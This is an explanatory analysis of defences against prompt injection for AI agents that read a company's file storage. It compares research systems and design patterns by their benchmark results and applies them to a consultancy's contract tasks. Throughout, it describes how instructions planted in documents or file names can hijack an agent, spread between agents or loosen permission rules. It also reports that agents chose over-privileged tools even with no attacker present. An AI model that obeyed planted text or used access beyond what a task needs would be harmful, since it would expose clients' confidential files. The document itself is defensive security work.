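Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a separate set of tasks, API-Bank. The scores below are the share of correct tool calls. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, isolates each tool behind its own language model.

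| Tools needed | No defence | SEAgent | IsolateGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 53.95% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 37.32% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 37.25% |

SEAgent's average running time stayed close to that of the undefended agent or below it, while IsolateGPT's at least doubled. But when the researchers switched on the memory module that SEAgent uses for longer conversations, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

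SEAgent's security and usefulness scores come from different benchmarks, so its 0% doesn't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the same rules would have blocked. An agent that pays an invoice has to act on outside text, and a strict rule could block the payment along with the attack.

SEAgent raised only two false alarms on API-Bank, both when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's text trigger those tools. The consultancy would face the same choice about whether to trust its suppliers' invoices.

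### What carries over to a mounted bucket

None of these experiments uses a mounted bucket. Agents reach AgentDojo's cloud drive and MiniScope's Google Storage through named tools. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has the design closest to a mount. It limits a coding agent that can read, write and edit files and run shell commands. The host program fixes the maximum permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any text from the code repository, and sub-agents can receive only a share of them.

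The attack success rates don't apply to agents with a shell, which have many more ways to read and send data than agents with a fixed list of tools. Checking each tool call is also less effective with a shell, because a script can open files that the command that runs it doesn't name. If the operator runs Progent as a proxy, calls to the agent's built-in tools bypass it.

The usefulness results may be too optimistic for a mount. When Progent blocks a call, it returns a message with the reason and an instruction to try something else. A mount usually returns only "Permission denied", which an agent might mistake for a fault and spend time trying to fix. Choosing permissions is also harder for a mount, because AgentDojo has 74 tools with descriptions, while the consultancy has 30,000 files, some with uninformative names like `scan0041.pdf`.

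The comparison of policies does carry over. A broker could keep the set of objects that a task may read, approve any change that removes objects from it, and ask a person to approve every addition. The broker wouldn't need a solver to compare two lists of object keys.

### Who decides what a task needs

All of these systems depend on knowing in advance what a task requires, which Christodorescu and colleagues consider hard to predict from a user's often incomplete request. A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its smallest set is unique. For the consultancy, permission to read 20 files and permission to query a search index of all the documents might each be enough for the contract summary. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is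 riskier.

An administrator can avoid predicting each task's needs by setting one policy for everything the agent does. Microsoft (2026) recommends role-based limits of this kind because agents chain actions across systems without a person approving each step. A fixed policy is easy to audit, and text in a document can't change it. But it has to cover every task the agent might perform, so it is usually too broad for any one of them. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes agents that have permanent access to every tool their role might need.

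Zhu and colleagues found six over-privileged deployments among real connectors, the add-ons that link assistants to other services. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call by default. Agents also use excess permissions even when there is no attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when one with fewer privileges would have been enough.

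A model can infer a narrower policy from the user's request, but the policy may be wrong. In MiniScope's comparison, even proprietary models missed the smallest set of permissions 17–30% of the time. Progent's result is more encouraging, since its initial policies cut attack success to 2.5% even without updates. The two findings are compatible because a policy can leave out the attacker's tool and still be wider than necessary. The request itself may also be unsafe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the task needs, which could happen when a user pastes in text from a stranger.

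The agent can also start with little access and request more as it works. This suits tasks whose needs emerge gradually, but the person who approves the requests may stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. For an assistant that runs shell commands, they expect users to face many commands they don't understand, some of which an attacker could disguise as harmless.

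How often users are asked for approval depends heavily on the permission system's design. MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use gave confirmation rates of 18–60%, depending on the type of user. At Progent's rate, 6% of policy updates would need approval.

How often people approve harmful requests is less clear. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, but most of those prompts were presumably legitimate, so a careful user might have approved just as many. Progent's 0% with human review is a best case because the researchers assumed a security-conscious user who would reject a malicious address. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. Progent's current check catches any such change, but the approver still has to refuse it.

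| Who sets the limits | Likely failure | Evidence on how often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator, in advance | Too broad | Six over-privileged connectors found; no overall rate |
| Model, from the request | Wrong permissions | 17–30% not minimal with proprietary models, 66–80% with open-source ones |
| User, when the agent asks | Approval without reading | No direct measurement; 6% of Progent's updates needed a decision |

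### Summarising one client's 20 files

For the contract summary, the consultancy can combine all three methods. Noyan proposes a similar approach, in which each role has a maximum set of permissions and a classifier selects from that set for each task.

As before, the employee's choice of client limits the agent to files in `client-042/`. A model that has seen only the request and the file names then selects 20 files. File names could carry an attack, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, because a supplier may have chosen some of them. But a model fooled by a file name still can't select anything outside the client's folder.

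Suppose the model gets the selection wrong a quarter of the time and then allows everything up to the maximum. This error rate is invented, but it falls within the range for proprietary models in MiniScope's test. With the earlier invented figures, each readable file adds $0.50 to the expected loss per planted document.

| Maximum | Readable after an error | Readable on average | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
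| Whole bucket | 30,000 files | 7,515 files | $3,758 |
| `client-042/` | 150 files | 52.5 files | $26 |

The fixed maximum limits the harm from the model's mistakes. The model may also miss a file that the agent then has to request. The broker could approve requests within `client-042/` automatically, but a hijacked agent could then request all 150 files. A cap of ten extra files per task would still let the agent get files the model missed, and the employee would have to approve anything beyond the cap.

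The broker should refuse any request for another client's files. If someone must be able to approve such a request, the prompt should read "This task is about client 42. The agent wants files from client 43." Most employees could judge that quickly, but they couldn't do the same with an AWS policy.

### Finding one clause across 200 clients

Suppose a partner wants every contract with a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end the agreement if the other is sold. The agent has to read every client's contracts to find them, so even a perfect policy would give it access to the documents an attacker is most likely to want.

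If a tenth of the files are contracts and their names identify them reliably, the credential can exclude the other 27,000 files. The expected loss for each planted document then falls from $15,000 to $1,500 on the invented figures, though contracts are probably worth more than the average file. If the names aren't reliable, the agent needs access to all 30,000 files and is more likely to encounter a planted instruction. If five documents contain one, and each has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 9.6%.

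Splitting the job into 200 tasks, each with a credential for one client, makes prefix scoping useful again, because a hijacked agent could then read at most 150 files. But if another model combines the results by reading a free-text report from each agent, an instruction planted in one client's folder can reach the model that holds every client's results. Text could pass between the agents in AWS's form-processing pipeline in the same way.

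### One isolated model for each file

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose restricting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. One of their six design patterns, map-reduce, suits the clause search well.

1. An ordinary program lists the files and fetches them one at a time. It holds the storage credential.
2. For each file, the program starts a fresh model with no tools, gives it the text and asks whether the contract contains the clause.
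3. The program accepts only "yes" or "no". It records any other answer as an error for a person to check.
4. It lists the files with a "yes" and gives the list to the partner.

The job still reads the entire bucket, but each model reads only one file and has no way to send anything. A planted instruction can make a model give the wrong answer about its own file, but that model has no access to another client's files. The program that fetches and converts the files still needs protection from ordinary software flaws, because a malicious PDF could attack it directly.

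Checking every file would again take about 60 million tokens, or six million if the program could pick out the 3,000 contracts. A keyword search would take much less compute, but it would miss scanned pages and unusual wording. The isolated models would also miss a clause that depends on a definition in another file.

The partner will probably want to see the clauses too. If the models copied them out, an attacker could put instructions in the answer. Each model could instead return the numbers of the first and last relevant lines, and the program could extract the passage for the partner to read. An attacker could still use text in the contract to choose which of its lines appear, so the program shouldn't pass them to an agent with tools.

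Other patterns allow more complex work but give weaker protection. With plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any documents. Planted text can't add a call, but it can change what an approved call does. In the researchers' example, an assistant allowed only to find and move files could still move confidential ones to a public network drive.

CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems, have the agent first write a program for the task. Security software can then trace where data would go before allowing the transfer. Christodorescu and colleagues note that this approach assumes tools with clear meanings, such as "read this contract" or "email this person". A shell command can do almost anything, so its data is harder to trace.

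### Limiting access or limiting actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for their patterns case by case and don't measure how many tasks the patterns would prevent. Ji and colleagues, who developed the rival system SEAgent, found that IsolateGPT's separation lowered correctness by up to 42 percentage points. SEAgent's information-flow rules lowered it by eight points on two-tool tasks without the memory module and had no measurable effect on the others. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL also reduces usefulness and requires changes to the agent's architecture, while FIDES needs somebody to label data sources in advance.

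The best argument for limiting access is that an agent can't leak a file it was never able to open, even through a channel nobody foresaw. A rule about data flows protects only the channels it covers, and few administrators would have thought to block ChatGPT's package notes or Hugging Face's download counts. Access limits also work with existing agents and ordinary shell tools, and they limit the damage from honest mistakes as well as attacks.

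Supporters of limiting actions can reply that access limits still expose the files the task needs. Those files included the loan estimates in the Cowork attack, and in the clause search they include every client's contracts. Shi and colleagues accept a similar limit by excluding attacks that stay within the least privilege needed for the task. If a model that reads untrusted text has no tools, even persuasive text can't make it take harmful actions.

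Access limits are the better choice for the contract summary. The agent has to compare 20 related files, follow references between them and write free text, which would be awkward for isolated models. The limits also prevent a theft from spreading beyond one client. Isolated models are better for the clause search because the question has a yes-or-no answer and the documents cover all 200 clients. Giving the search to an agent with a shell and the whole bucket mounted would be quicker to set up, but then only the model's resistance to injection and the network rules would protect the files.

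The consultancy can also use both in turn. If the search finds 60 contracts and the partner wants an agent to compare them, the broker can copy those 60 files to a new prefix and issue a credential for it. A planted contract could get onto the list by making the isolated model that reads it answer "yes", so the comparing agent might still read an injection. That agent could reach only 60 files instead of 30,000, and the expected loss would be $30.
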